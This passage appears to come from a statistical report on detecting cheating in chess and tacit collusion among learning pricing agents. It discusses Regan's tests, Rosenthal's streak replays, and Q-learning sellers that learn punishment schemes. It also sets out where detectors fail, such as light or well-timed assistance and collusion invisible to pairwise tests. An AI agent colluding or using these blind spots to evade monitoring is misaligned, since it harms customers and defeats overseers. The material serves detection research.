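| Threshold | Honest players flagged | Over the board | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 2.5 | 1 in 161 | 2% | 77% |
| z = 3 | 1 in 741 | 7% | 94% |
| z = 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 76% | 99.8% |
| z = 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 99.7% | over 99.99% |

This explains Regan's two thresholds. He accepts z = 5 as grounds for a judgment based on statistics alone, and requires at least z = 2.5 for strong support of other evidence. A score of 2.5 means little by itself in over-the-board play, but *Predictive Modeling and Fraud Detection in Chess* (Regan, 2017) suggests that evidence such as a phone found in a player's pocket might raise the prior probability of cheating to 30% or 50%. From a prior of 30%, a z-score of 2.5 raises the probability to 98.6%. The other evidence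 has to be separate from the moves. A complaint that someone played like a computer adds little, because the test already measures that.

The table overstates the odds of guilt if the test misses many cheaters. If an online test at z = 4 caught only one cheater in ten, the odds would fall from 600 to 1 to about 60 to 1. Regan argues that they would stay at 600 to 1 because false alarms also become ten times rarer, but the threshold fixes the rate of false alarms at about 1 in 30,000 honest players, however many cheaters the test misses.

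Pooling scores from several players raises a similar problem. Regan imagines a tournament with 500 players in which three of them score 3.54, each a 1-in-5,000 result. He combines the scores as 3 × 3.54/√3 = 6.13, which corresponds to odds of over a billion to one, and concludes that someone almost certainly cheated, even after allowing for the size of the field. That formula is right for three players chosen in advance, but these are the three highest scorers out of 500. A field of 500 honest players would include three or more such scores about once in 6,500 tournaments, which is still strong evidence but far weaker than a billion to one. Anyone who picks the few most suspicious agents from a large population and pools their scores this way will make the same mistake.

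### What engine agreement misses

Barnes and Hernandez-Castro examined the weaknesses of engine comparisons in *On the limits of engine analysis for cheating detection in chess*. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, summarises the pitfalls they found as selection effects, multiple testing and dependence on context. Regan adopted his test for equally good moves on Barnes and Hernandez-Castro's recommendation. In Keren's experiments with games between chess programs, help on a few moves per game was enough to raise a player's results substantially.

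Help on only a few moves is hard to detect. Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, simulated honest and assisted players and found that their test had almost no power when the assistance was light. They warn that passing the test does not show that a player is innocent.

Turk and Polson also prove that Regan's z-score ignores order. It depends on how many moves match the engine's, so changing where those moves fall in a game leaves it unchanged. In their simulation, cheaters had the same totals as honest players but made their best moves just after the hardest positions. Regan's score did no better than chance at telling them apart. A statistic that tracks whether good moves follow difficult positions ranked a cheater's game above an honest one 75% of the time. When cheaters instead took a little help on every move, this statistic did poorly and simple totals caught nearly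 all of them.

These results come from artificial data, and the simulation favours the new statistic because it assumes that help shows up one move after a position becomes difficult. A real cheater would presumably want help with the difficult position itself. But the proof doesn't depend on that assumption. Eighteen engine matches in a row give the same z-score as eighteen scattered through a game if the positions are the same, but a run test can distinguish them.

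Turk and Polson's method also avoids the multiple-testing problem that comes from checking a player after every game. It turns each game into a factor that averages at most 1 for an honest player, and multiplies the factors as games arrive. The chance that an honest player's product ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. This guarantee requires an accurate model of honest play and independent games. If both conditions hold, the method would suit a log of agents' actions that grows every day.

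### From move probabilities to a run test

Regan's probabilities can replace the legal-move shares in Segal's calculation. The following step is a derivation that joins the two methods. Segal did not take it, since he used Fritz only to compare the quality of moves. Let A_t be the set of legal moves on turn t that count as a success, such as all moves to light squares. The success probability is the sum of the model's probabilities for those moves:

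P(success on turn t) = Σ p_{i,t}, summed over the moves i in A_t

Adding the probabilities is valid because a player makes exactly one move per turn. The sum for each turn replaces Segal's p_i in the matrices of the Markov chain embedding, and the rest of the calculation stays the same.

A position from a 2014 German league game shows how much this can matter. Black has just captured a pawn on d4, a dark square, and White can recapture in three ways. White has 42 legal moves, by a count from the diagram, and 23 of them go to dark squares, so Segal's method gives a dark-square move a probability of 0.55. In *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), Regan's original model, fitted to players rated about 2050, gives the three recaptures probabilities of 0.576, 0.140 and 0.102, which total 0.82 before counting any other dark-square move. White recaptured on d4 in all 155 recorded games that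 reached this position.

The differences multiply over a run. Ten dark-square moves in a row from positions like this one would have a probability of 0.002 using the legal-move share and at least 0.13 using the model. The actual record suggests that even the model's figure is too low here, because players know this opening by heart. Regan excludes well-known opening positions from his cheating tests.

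For two agents, the analyst needs the probability that their actions match. If a_t and b_t are the two agents' success probabilities in round t, and the agents act independently given what both can see, that probability is

m_t = a_t·b_t + (1 − a_t)(1 − b_t)

For sellers, a_t would be the sum over all prices that count as a rise, and simulated sellers would replace the chess engine.

This calculation, Segal's, and Regan and Haworth's model all treat each choice as independent of the earlier ones, given the position. Regan compensates by widening the standard deviation of the match count. That correction works for totals but doesn't measure how much longer runs become when players follow plans. A run test would need its own check, such as comparing the predicted longest runs with those in a large set of honest games.

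### What an engine baseline needs

An engine baseline has to be fitted to honest play by comparable players. *Fraught Issues in Statistical Chess Cheating Detection* (2023) explains that Regan trained his model on in-person games from 2010 to 2019 in which both players were within ten points of the same rating mark. Cheating is rare in such games, so the few cheaters hardly affect the fit. Ensuring that players are comparable is harder. During the pandemic, many young players improved while their official ratings stayed the same, so the model compared them with weaker players. This led to unwarranted suspicions, and Regan now adds an estimate of the missing points to such players' ratings.

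Small errors of this kind matter more as the record gets longer. Suppose the baseline puts a player's match rate at 50% when it should be 51%. This adds about 0.3 to the z-score over 250 moves and 2 over 10,000, because the error grows in proportion to the number of moves while the standard deviation grows only with its square root. Agents can easily produce 10,000 actions, so screening them may require a more accurate baseline than screening players in a chess tournament.

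To check for false alarms, Regan drew 10,000 sets of nine games at each rating level and treated each set as the record of one imaginary player. He then widened the standard deviations until the z-scores followed the bell curve. This is a good test of the model, but each imaginary player combines games from several real ones, whose individual styles partly cancel out, so real players may vary more than the imaginary ones.

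A baseline's errors must also be unrelated to the pattern being tested. A baseline can be right on average but wrong in the situations where the pattern occurs. At the 2024 Candidates tournaments, which select challengers for the world titles, the players' moves were about as good overall as their average rating of 2627 would predict. But moves made within five seconds matched a rating well over 3000, while those that took at least ten minutes matched one of about 2200, probably because players move quickly when the choice is easy. If the type of move being counted is common among quick replies, a baseline that leaves out thinking time will give the wrong expected count.

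A model can predict the total number of successes correctly and still misjudge the probability of a run, because its errors may cancel only in the total. Suppose a player's true success probability is 0.95 for ten moves and 0.65 for the next ten, while the model gives 0.8 throughout. The model correctly predicts an average of 16 successes in 20 moves, but it gives an 11% chance that the first ten all succeed, when the true chance is 60%. Regan found an extreme case in 2017. A trial version of his model matched the overall frequencies of moves five to ten times as closely as the old one, but in one position it gave almost no chance to a rook move that 94 of 911 players had chosen.

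Checking the baseline on the kind of action the run test will count can reveal such problems. Regan compares predicted and actual frequencies for captures, retreats and knight moves. In the 2017 trial, most measures fitted well, but some for captures and retreats did not, which he put down to human habits. A run test on the colour of squares would need the same comparison for light-square moves, in positions like those where the run occurred.

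If some error remains, the analyst can bias the test towards innocence. Regan treats players as if they were rated 25 points higher than they are, which makes good moves less surprising. Slightly raising each success probability has the same effect on a run test. This works only if the analyst chooses in advance which runs to look for, because raising the probability of light squares lowers the probability of dark ones.

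## Nakamura's winning streaks and calibration by simulation

In November 2023, Vladimir Kramnik questioned a streak by Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of blitz (fast chess). Nakamura had won 45 of 46 games on Chess.com and drawn the other. Kramnik did not directly accuse Nakamura of cheating, but many people took his remarks as an accusation. The site announced in *Regarding Recent Accusations* (Chess.com, 2023) that it had generated nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating.

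Chess.com's chief executive, Erik Allebest, later asked Jeffrey Rosenthal, a statistician at the University of Toronto, for an independent analysis. The company supplied the data but did not pay him. In *An Investigation into Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess*, Rosenthal (2025) tested whether Nakamura's streaks were more extreme than independent games between players with the same ratings would produce, and found that they were not. He simulated the whole record many times, with chance alone deciding each game, and counted how often the simulations contained streaks as unlikely as the real ones.

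Rosenthal introduces the idea with a coin. The chance that 12 flips all land heads is 1 in 4,096. But 10,000 flips contain 833 separate blocks of 12, and the chance that at least one block is all heads is 1 − (1 − 1/4,096)^833, or 18.4%. The true chance of a streak is higher, because a streak can also begin in the middle of a block. When Rosenthal simulated 10,000 flips a thousand times, 69.8% of the sequences had at least 12 heads in a row. The counting approximation for coins gives almost the same answer, 70%, but chess needs a simulation because the probability changes with every opponent and draws complicate the definition of a streak.

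### A probability for every game

Nakamura played 57,421 games on the site between January 2014 and July 2024. He won 45,409, drew 4,943 and lost 7,069. To estimate his chances in each one, Rosenthal used 293,047 games by seven top players, including Nakamura. He grouped them by the difference between the two players' ratings, took White's average score in each group (a win counts 1 and a draw ½), and fitted a curve to the averages:

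S = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B + 18)/381))

S is White's expected score, A is White's rating and B is Black's. The 18 is the advantage of moving first, measured in rating points. A second curve gives the chance of a draw, and the chance of a win follows from the two:

D = 0.120 × exp(−((A − B + 19)/417)²)

W = S − D/2

For example, a player with White who is rated 253 points above the opponent has an expected score of 0.84, with an 80% chance of a win and an 8% chance of a draw. With Black, the same player wins 76% of the time.

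Multiplying these chances along a streak is valid only if the games are independent once the ratings and colours are known. Rosenthal checked this by subtracting the expected score from the actual score in each of Nakamura's games. The correlation between these excess scores was almost zero, both for successive games and for games further apart. He found the same for other players in the data, and Kramnik agreed with this finding. If wins did tend to follow wins, long streaks would be more common than the calculation assumes, and an honest streak would look more surprising than it should.

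### Ranking the streaks

Rosenthal counts a series of games as a streak if it has no losses and at most one draw. Counting only wins would have excluded the disputed streak, and allowing any number of draws would have let a player continue a streak without winning. He chose this definition after the dispute began, which risks bias, but he also tried counting only wins and reached similar conclusions. Nakamura's record contains 8,069 streaks under the main definition, some overlapping, and 226 are at least 30 games long.

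Each streak has a raw probability, which is the chance of doing at least as well in those particular games. For a streak with one draw, it is the chance of winning every game plus the chance of winning all but one and drawing that one:

raw probability = W₁W₂…Wₙ + Σ_j D_j × (the product of the other games' W)

Nakamura's longest streak, 121 games, is not especially unlikely, with a 12.8% chance by the game-by-game calculation. His rating averaged 3016 and his opponents' averaged 1579. If every opponent had been 1,437 points weaker, the chance would have been about 98%, so a few much stronger opponents must account for nearly all the risk of the streak ending.

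The disputed streak has a raw probability of about 1 in 521. The least likely streak, 41 games in March 2020, has a raw probability of 1 in 6,943. It was a third as long as the longest streak, but Nakamura's opponents were on average only 253 points weaker than he was.

*Fast Algorithm for Calculating Probability of Chess Winning Streaks* (Diao, 2025) offers an exact alternative to simulation when only the length of a streak matters. Like Markov chain embedding, the algorithm allows a different chance of winning in each game. In one test with 30,000 games, it gave a 52.03% chance of at least 103 wins in a row, and 10,000 simulations gave 52.32%. Diao acknowledges that streak length alone doesn't account for the strength of the opponents. Rosenthal's ranking by raw probability does.

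### Replaying the record 10,000 times

A raw probability of 1 in 521 would be striking if the 46 games had been chosen in advance, but Nakamura's record contains 1,248 separate blocks of that length. If each block had a 1-in-521 chance of such a streak, there would be a 91% chance of at least one in the record, even without counting streaks that cross from one block to the next. This figure is rough because the opponents differed from block to block.

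The simulation avoids this simplification. Rosenthal kept the actual ratings and colours for all 57,421 games and drew new results from the fitted curves. He repeated this 10,000 times and each time ranked the streaks by raw probability. He then compared the least likely real streak with the least likely one in each replay, the second least likely with the second, and so on for 21 ranks. These were the 21 streaks of at least 25 games with a raw probability below 1 in 200. Some of the results were:

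| Rank | Games in streak | Raw probability | Replays with a streak at least as unlikely at that rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 1 in 6,943 | 45.0% |
| 2 | 57 | 1 in 5,248 | 20.1% |
| 3 | 61 | 1 in 3,058 | 18.3% |
| 4 | 26 | 1 in 2,437 | 12.3% |
| 5 | 54 | 1 in 1,093 | 39.8% |
| 11 (disputed) | 46 | 1 in 521 | 25.9% |

Nearly half the replays contained a streak at least as unlikely as Nakamura's least likely one. His record has four streaks with probabilities of 1 in 2,437 or less, which happened in 12.3% of replays, the lowest of the 21 percentages. Comparing whole rankings also answers Kramnik's complaint that Rosenthal's first version concentrated on the one or two least likely streaks.

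Picking the lowest of 21 percentages is a form of multiple testing, so 12.3% overstates how unusual the record is. An analyst could correct for this with the same replays by ranking each one against the others, noting its lowest percentage, and counting how many replays have a lowest percentage of 12.3% or less. Unlike a Bonferroni correction, this method accounts for how closely related the ranks are.

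The number of replays limits how small a p-value the method can measure. With 10,000 replays, the 45.0% has a standard error of half a percentage point. But an analyst who tests all 4,950 pairs among a hundred agents, with a Bonferroni correction, needs a p-value of about 0.00001. No pair can pass that threshold with fewer than 99,000 replays, even if no replay matches the real run.

### Kramnik's objections and a fit without the suspect

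Kramnik called the first version of the study "completely ridiculous", according to *Professor Finds Nakamura's Winning Streaks Statistically Normal, Kramnik Dismisses It* (Svensen, 2024), an article on Chess.com's own news site. He objected that Rosenthal had mixed games with different time limits and had applied the Elo formula to ratings that Chess.com calculates with a different method, Glicko. Glicko also accounts for how uncertain each rating is, and Chess.com could not supply that information. Rosenthal answered that his curve is fitted to actual results and matches them well, however the site calculates its ratings.

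The objection about time limits was more substantial, because one-minute and three-minute chess are different games with separate ratings. Rosenthal therefore repeated the analysis using only three-minute games with no time added per move. This left 35,449 of Nakamura's games, including the whole disputed streak.

Kramnik also argued that Nakamura's games should not help set the standard for judging Nakamura. This is a sound principle, and Regan likewise keeps the games under suspicion out of his estimate of a player's skill. Nakamura's games were more than a quarter of the three-minute data, so Rosenthal fitted the curves again to the 92,872 games that did not involve him. The results were:

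| Analysis | Disputed streak | Least likely streak | Replays with one at least as unlikely | Lowest percentage at any rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 1 in 521 | 1 in 6,943 | 45.0% | 12.3% |
| Three-minute games | 1 in 231 | 1 in 3,380 | 46.2% | 39.9% |
| Three-minute games, fitted without Nakamura's | 1 in 192 | 1 in 2,662 | 54.8% | 48.2% |

Both changes made the streaks look less surprising. They also show how much a raw probability depends on the fitted curves. In the first version, *Probabilities of Streaks in Online Chess* (Rosenthal, 2024), slightly different curves gave the disputed streak a probability of 1 in 830 and the least likely one 1 in 11,571. But 43 of the 100 replays in that version had a less likely streak, close to the later 45.0%. The percentages are more stable because the replays use the same curves as the raw probabilities, so a small error in the curves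 affects both sides of the comparison.

Some of the percentages in the two refits are suspiciously high. In the fit without Nakamura's games, the streak at the same rank as the disputed one was at least as unlikely in 98.2% of replays, and the percentages for most other ranks were also above 95%. His real record therefore had fewer unlikely streaks than the model predicts, probably because the refitted curves slightly overstate his chances of winning. A test using a baseline with this error could miss unusual streaks. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the refits, since the percentages in the original analysis range from 12.3% to 66.3%.

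Leaving Nakamura's games out of the new curves also doesn't remove his influence completely, because his rating still comes from his results. As Rosenthal points out, a player who cheated consistently would get a higher rating, and the wins would then look normal. A player who cheated in every second game might have no long streaks, while an honest player who improved quickly might have many surprising ones. Rosenthal's study therefore tests for unexpected streaks, not for cheating. An analyst of AI agents would have the same problem if the baseline used a seller's past profits to predict its future ones.

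Kramnik also asked why Nakamura had 21 streaks with a raw probability below 1 in 200 while Magnus Carlsen, the top-rated player, had one. Carlsen had played only 5,104 games on the site, so at Nakamura's rate of one such streak per 2,700 games, he would have had about two. Carlsen's longest streak was only 32 games, but he also faced stronger opponents. His average rating advantage was 242 points, compared with Nakamura's 400.

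### Choosing a streak after seeing it

Other statisticians disagreed about whether Kramnik could fairly single out the 46 games. In *Kramnik vs Nakamura*, Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov (2024) put the chance of the streak at 2.9%. They combined this with a prior of one cheater in 10,000 players and got a 99.6% probability that Nakamura had not cheated. Their 2.9% is about 15 times Rosenthal's raw probability, partly because they treated the expected score as the chance of a win and allowed the one game Nakamura didn't win to be a loss.

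Nakamura had complained that Kramnik cherry-picked the streak from thousands of games. Maharaj and colleagues rejected this, citing the likelihood principle, under which the rule for when to stop collecting data does not affect what the data show. But *A Chess Scandal Revisited*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, explains that the principle doesn't apply here because it lets an analyst ignore only results that could have occurred but didn't, and Nakamura's other games were played. Choosing a streak because it looks suspicious and then testing how suspicious it is uses the same data twice. The analyst should either test the whole record or use the streak to form a hypothesis and test it on other games.

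Rosenthal replayed the whole record and separately analysed the 2,312 three-minute games from January to July 2024, after the dispute had begun. No percentage for those games was below 41.9%. Kramnik had already pointed to streaks from those months, so this wasn't a completely fresh test.

The end of a streak is also chosen after the fact, so a test of the streak alone leaves out the bad results that follow. In *Have I Been Cheating at Wordle?* (2023), Regan reports that his cheating test gave normal z-scores, between 0.6 and 1.7, for the moves in the 46 games. Nakamura then played six more games against the same opponent and lost two. Including these games lowered the z-scores to between −0.20 and 0.5.

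Regan also found that Nakamura played 50 to 75 rating points better than expected in the 46 games, while his opponents played more than 200 points worse. He concluded that calculations based on a rating gap of 300 to 400 points should use 500 to 600 instead. Rosenthal's curves give about a 1-in-220 chance of scoring at least 45.5 out of 46 with a constant gap of 350 points, and about a 1-in-4 chance with a gap of 550. But a baseline for calculating how surprising a streak was should use only what was known before each game, which rules out the wider gap. The games are in the sample because Nakamura won them, and people usually lose when they play badly, so the opponents' poor play is partly a result of the selection.

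Even a well-calibrated test provides little evidence when success is nearly certain anyway. *A Chess Scandal Revisited II*, on Bayesian Spectacles, makes this point about Nakamura, who is so much stronger than most of his online opponents that computer help would hardly change his results. The same would be true of two sellers that independently match on 98% of days. They have a 36% chance of matching for 50 days in a row, so even perfect coordination would less than triple the chance of that run.

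### Two traps in checking for independence

Rosenthal found that Nakamura's excess scores are almost uncorrelated between successive games, but his actual scores had correlations of nearly 0.1 between games up to five apart. The correlation disappears partly because the expected scores account for the strength of his opponents, as a good baseline should, and partly because the site updates both players' ratings after every game. A player in good form soon gets a higher rating, which makes further wins less surprising.

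This second effect can hide the pattern that a run test is meant to detect. Suppose a firm wins 50% of its auctions in normal months and 90% while a cartel is operating, each half the time. Successive results would have a correlation of about 0.19. But if the baseline is updated from recent results and quickly moves to 90%, the excess scores will be uncorrelated, and the calculated chance of 20 wins in a row will be 12%. With a baseline fixed at the firm's long-term average of 70%, it would be 0.08%. One solution is to use a baseline from before the suspected period, though a firm that has since cut its costs will then look suspicious.

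The other trap affects anyone who checks for dependence by asking how often a success follows a success. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, prove that this share is biased downwards in short sequences. Take three flips of a fair coin and look only at flips that come right after heads:

| Sequence | Flips that follow heads | Share of heads among them |
|---|---|---|
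| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six sequences that have a share are equally likely, and their shares average 5/12, even though the flips are independent and four of the eight flips that follow heads are heads. The average falls below 1/2 because each sequence counts once, however many of its flips follow heads. HHH supplies two of the four heads but counts only once, while THT, HTT and HTH each count once with a single tail.

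The bias is larger for longer streaks. In 100 fair flips, the expected share of heads after five heads in a row is about 35%. Miller and Sanjurjo showed that the bias had distorted a 1985 basketball experiment, in which Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky had 26 college players take up to 100 shots each. The players hit 49% of shots after three hits and 45% after three misses, which looked like no real difference. But a player with a constant 50% chance would, on average, do 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses. Correcting for the bias raised the average difference from 3 points to 13, which is good evidence that players do have hot streaks.

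The bias is negligible in a sequence of 57,421 games, but agents' logs may consist of many short sequences. If thousands of pairs of bidders met in only three auctions each and matched at random half the time, the average share of matches after a match would be 42%, which an analyst might mistake for bidders taking turns. Pooling the counts from all pairs removes the bias when every pair has the same match rate, but creates an upward bias when the rates differ. If half the pairs match 50% of the time and the other half 90%, the overall rate is 70%, but the pooled rate after a match is 76%, because pairs that match often contribute more of the auctions that follow a match.

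Miller and Sanjurjo avoid the bias by shuffling each player's hits and misses and recalculating the difference for the shuffled sequences, which have the same bias as the original. This assumes that a player's chance of success never changes. When it does change, the analyst can use replays like Rosenthal's instead of shuffling. The analyst simulates each short sequence from the baseline's probabilities and calculates the same share for the real and simulated data.

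## Simulated sellers whose collusion can be checked

Segal, Regan and Rosenthal had to judge players without knowing who was honest, but researchers who simulate sellers can check whether the programs collude. They can read a program's whole pricing policy, force it to cut its price and record how its rival responds. They can then compare the result of a run test with a known answer.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes the best-known simulation of this kind. Two simple programs learned to keep prices high without communicating or being told to collude. Learning programs have improved greatly since then, but studies from 2026 still use the same simulated market.

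### How the sellers learn

Two sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to supply. In every period, both choose a price at the same time from a list of 15. Seller 1's sales are

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

A seller gains customers by undercutting its rival, and the 1 at the end of the formula stands for customers who buy nothing. Multiplying sales by the margin, p₁ − 1, gives the profit. When both sellers charge the same price, the formula gives these profits:

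| Price | Profit per seller in each period |
|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 0.223 |
| 1.78 (a price the programs often learned) | 0.322 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.337 |

At the competitive price, neither seller can earn more in the current period by changing its own price. The monopoly price gives the highest joint profit.

The programs start with no knowledge of this market and learn by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each seller keeps a table with a row for every possible pair of prices in the last period, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 rows. Each row holds 15 estimates, one for the long-run profit from each price the seller could charge next. In every period, the seller goes through three steps:

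1. It finds the row for last period's prices.
2. It charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, or sometimes a random price as an experiment.
3. It uses the profit it earned to update the estimate for the price it charged.

The update is a weighted average of old and new information:

new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next row)

The 0.95 is the discount factor, which makes profit count for 5% less with each period of delay. Suppose a seller's estimate for cutting its price is 6.00. The cut earns 0.354 now but leads to a row whose best estimate is only 6.10. The new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.354 + 0.95 × 6.10) = 6.02. Charging 1.78 forever is worth more, 0.322/0.05 or about 6.4, so the seller keeps charging 1.78. A program that never plans ahead can still learn this way that a price cut reduces its later profit.

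All prices are random at first. The chance of a random price then falls steadily, to one half after about 170,000 periods and 1% after 1.15 million. A simulation ends when the best price in every row has stayed the same for 100,000 periods, which takes between 400,000 and several million periods.

Calvano and colleagues ran this simulation 1,000 times. On average, the sellers' profits ended up 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure stayed between 70% and 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and amount of experimentation. It fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

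### The response to a price cut

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that learn badly may also charge too much. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran two checks. First, they removed the conditions that make collusion possible. Sellers with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, and punishment does not deter sellers that give little weight to future profits. In both cases, prices fell to near the competitive level.

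Second, they took sellers that had finished learning and forced one to cut its price for a single period. By the demand formula, a seller that cuts from 1.78 to 1.60 while its rival stays at 1.78 raises its profit from 0.322 to 0.354. In the next period, the rival typically dropped to about 1.54. The seller that had made the cut was free to choose again, but it charged only slightly more than its rival. At these prices it would earn about 0.25, losing more than twice what it had gained from the cut. Prices then rose gradually, and the punishment usually ended within five to seven periods.

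Economists call this a reward–punishment scheme because sellers earn high profits as long as they keep to the high price and lose money for a while if they don't. More than 95% of the forced cuts were unprofitable once later losses were included. After a small cut, both sellers lowered their prices even further in the next period before prices recovered. This is good evidence of punishment, because prices that were only drifting back to their usual level would not fall further first.

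### Faster learners and remaining doubts

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites two studies that question these results. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) concluded that the simulations don't provide enough evidence that Q-learning systematically learns to collude. Abada and Lambin showed that prices can look collusive because the programs experimented too little to find better ones.

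Another objection was that the sellers learned too slowly. German petrol stations change their prices about once an hour, so a million periods would take 114 years. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer method called soft actor-critic in the same market. It uses one neural network to estimate the long-run value of prices and another to choose them. Q-learning updates one table entry at a time, but training a neural network on one price also changes its estimates for similar prices. Frick's sellers could learn to collude within about 50,000 periods, or around six years of hourly prices.

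They did so less reliably. In 36% of simulations, the sellers learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the rest, a cut typically raised profit by hundredths of a percent, so the sellers had little to gain from undercutting each other. A test that looks for punishment could miss the high prices in those simulations.

Part of the debate concerns "asynchronous" learning, a term from work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes. An asynchronous learner such as Q-learning learns only about the price it has just charged, while a synchronous learner also uses economic theory to work out what the other prices would have earned. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Collusion*, replied that the asynchronous programs in that work experiment differently from earlier ones, and that asynchronous learners learn genuine collusion if their experiments are random.

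Sellers can also be asynchronous in a different sense, by changing their prices at different times. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* summarises a 2021 study by Klein in which Q-learning sellers took turns setting prices and learned Edgeworth cycles. In such a cycle, sellers undercut each other step by step until one jumps back to a high price and the undercutting starts again.

### What a run test sees

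A seller that has finished learning and stopped experimenting always responds to the same pair of prices in the same way. With only 225 possible pairs, the two sellers must eventually return to a pair they have already charged, and from then on they repeat the same sequence of prices. The sellers settled on constant prices in 64% of the 1,000 simulations, alternated between two pairs of prices in 24%, and had longer cycles in 12%.

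Competitive sellers settle on steady prices, just as colluding sellers do. If "neither seller changed its price" counts as a success, two sellers that stay at 1.47 and two that stay at 1.78 both produce a run that never ends. Because costs never change in this simulation, steady prices are not evidence of collusion.

Experiments break up the runs but don't help to tell competitive pricing from collusive pricing, because they are equally frequent in both. If each seller experiments 1% of the time, the chance that neither does so in a given period is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, so an experiment occurs about once every 50 periods on average. The observed runs are slightly longer, about 54 periods on average, because one experiment in 15 picks the usual price and so doesn't interrupt the run.

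Colluding sellers differ from competitive ones in how long their prices stay unusual after an experiment. Suppose competitive sellers return immediately to their usual prices, so at least one price is unusual in about 2% of periods. If a success is now a period with an unusual price, the counting formula gives a 1-in-650 chance of four or more successes in a row anywhere in 10,000 periods. Colluding sellers that take five to seven periods to recover would produce such a run after almost every one of their roughly 200 experiments. A run test can therefore detect this kind of collusion, but only if it counts periods with unusual prices instead of periods without them.

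The weak point is the assumption that competitive sellers recover at once. A Q-learning seller has a best price for every row of its table, including rows it has rarely visited, where its estimates may be poor. Its price may therefore wander for several periods after an experiment, even if it isn't punishing anyone. Experiments also overlap. If two sellers each experiment 1% of the time, there is an 11% chance of another experiment in the six periods after the first.

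A price cut is more suspicious when it follows a rival's increase than when it follows a rival's cut, unless costs or demand fell at the same time. A seller that cuts its price after its rival does may just be competing for customers. But when a rival raises its price, a competitive seller has reason to raise its own. The best one-period response to a rival's price of 1.78 is 1.60, well above the competitive price of 1.47. Calvano and colleagues found that their sellers instead punished any move away from the usual prices. In a simulation they mapped in full, prices that started anywhere else first fell and then recovered.

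Tests that look only at how sellers respond to each other can also miss collusion. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, trained "blind" sellers that remembered their own last price but never saw their rival's. Their prices and profits still ended up closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When Courthoud forced one seller to cut its price, the rival didn't react, but the seller punished itself by lowering its price further before returning to normal.

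This is stable because of how the sellers learn. When a blind seller tries a price cut, its usual policy takes over in the next period and lowers the price again. That reduces its profits, so its estimate for the original cut stays low. To discover that undercutting is profitable, the seller would have to experiment with the same low price twice in a row, which is very unlikely once experiments are rare.

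Whether this counts as collusion is debatable, since neither seller threatens the other. The run of low prices after a cut is visible in a single seller's record, but a test of whether one blind seller reacts to the other would find nothing. For a run test, this is the reverse of the case Xu and colleagues constructed, in which only a test on pairs could detect the collusion.

### Simulated sellers as the engine

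Simulated sellers can also provide the baseline for judging a real market. The analyst builds a model of the market, runs competitive, colluding and experimenting sellers in it, and checks which produce prices like those observed. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* proposes such a procedure for two sellers.

The paper's baseline for honest play comes from a game between the programs' designers. Each designer chooses how fast a Q-learning seller learns, how often it experiments and how heavily it weights future profits. The paper simulated a million combinations of these choices, 40 times each, and found exactly one in which neither designer could do better by changing only their own settings. At those settings, each seller experiments 28% of the time, so prices are noisy and on average only slightly above the competitive level.

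The procedure checks whether the observed prices are noisy, whether the two sellers' prices follow similar patterns, and whether the average price is near the bottom of the price range. Failing any of these checks counts against the idea that the designers chose their settings independently. The paper suggests making the checks by comparing the observed prices with simulated ones using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two sets in the share of prices at or below any given level. For example, if 60% of observed prices are at most 1.60 but 90% of simulated ones are, the gap is at least 0.30.

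Under this procedure, sellers with steady prices fail the first question even if they charge the competitive price, because a seller that never experiments isn't using the best settings. That question therefore tests how the designers chose their settings rather than whether customers pay too much. A shopkeeper who sets prices by hand and rarely changes them would also fail.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also assumes that observations are independent. With 5,000 independent prices and a very large simulated sample, a gap of more than 0.019 would occur by chance only 5% of the time. But if a seller changes its price only every 50 periods, the record contains about 100 separate prices, so the threshold should be about 0.136, and using 0.019 would produce many false alarms. The test also ignores order, so a price war followed by a slow recovery gives the same result as those prices in random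 order.

Rosenthal's method of replaying the whole record avoids both problems. The simulated records have the same tendency for prices to persist, so the analyst doesn't need to assume independence. The analyst can also compare any statistic that matters, such as the average time prices take to recover after an experiment.

This approach depends on simulating the right kind of seller. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* identifies uncertainty about which algorithms firms use as its greatest limitation. For example, suppose the real sellers are competitive and each experiments 1% of the time, but the analyst simulates sellers that each experiment 28% of the time. Over 10,000 periods, the longest stretch without an experiment is typically about 263 periods for the real sellers and 13 for the simulated ones. The analyst would wrongly rule out competition as an explanation for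 the real sellers' steady prices.

Even the competitive level depends on the learner. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* trained sellers that put very little weight on future profits, and their profits still rose 20% of the way to the monopoly level. It is safest to simulate several plausible competitive learners and raise an alarm only if the record would be unusual for all of them. The simulation must also include any information the real sellers have, such as a shared demand signal.

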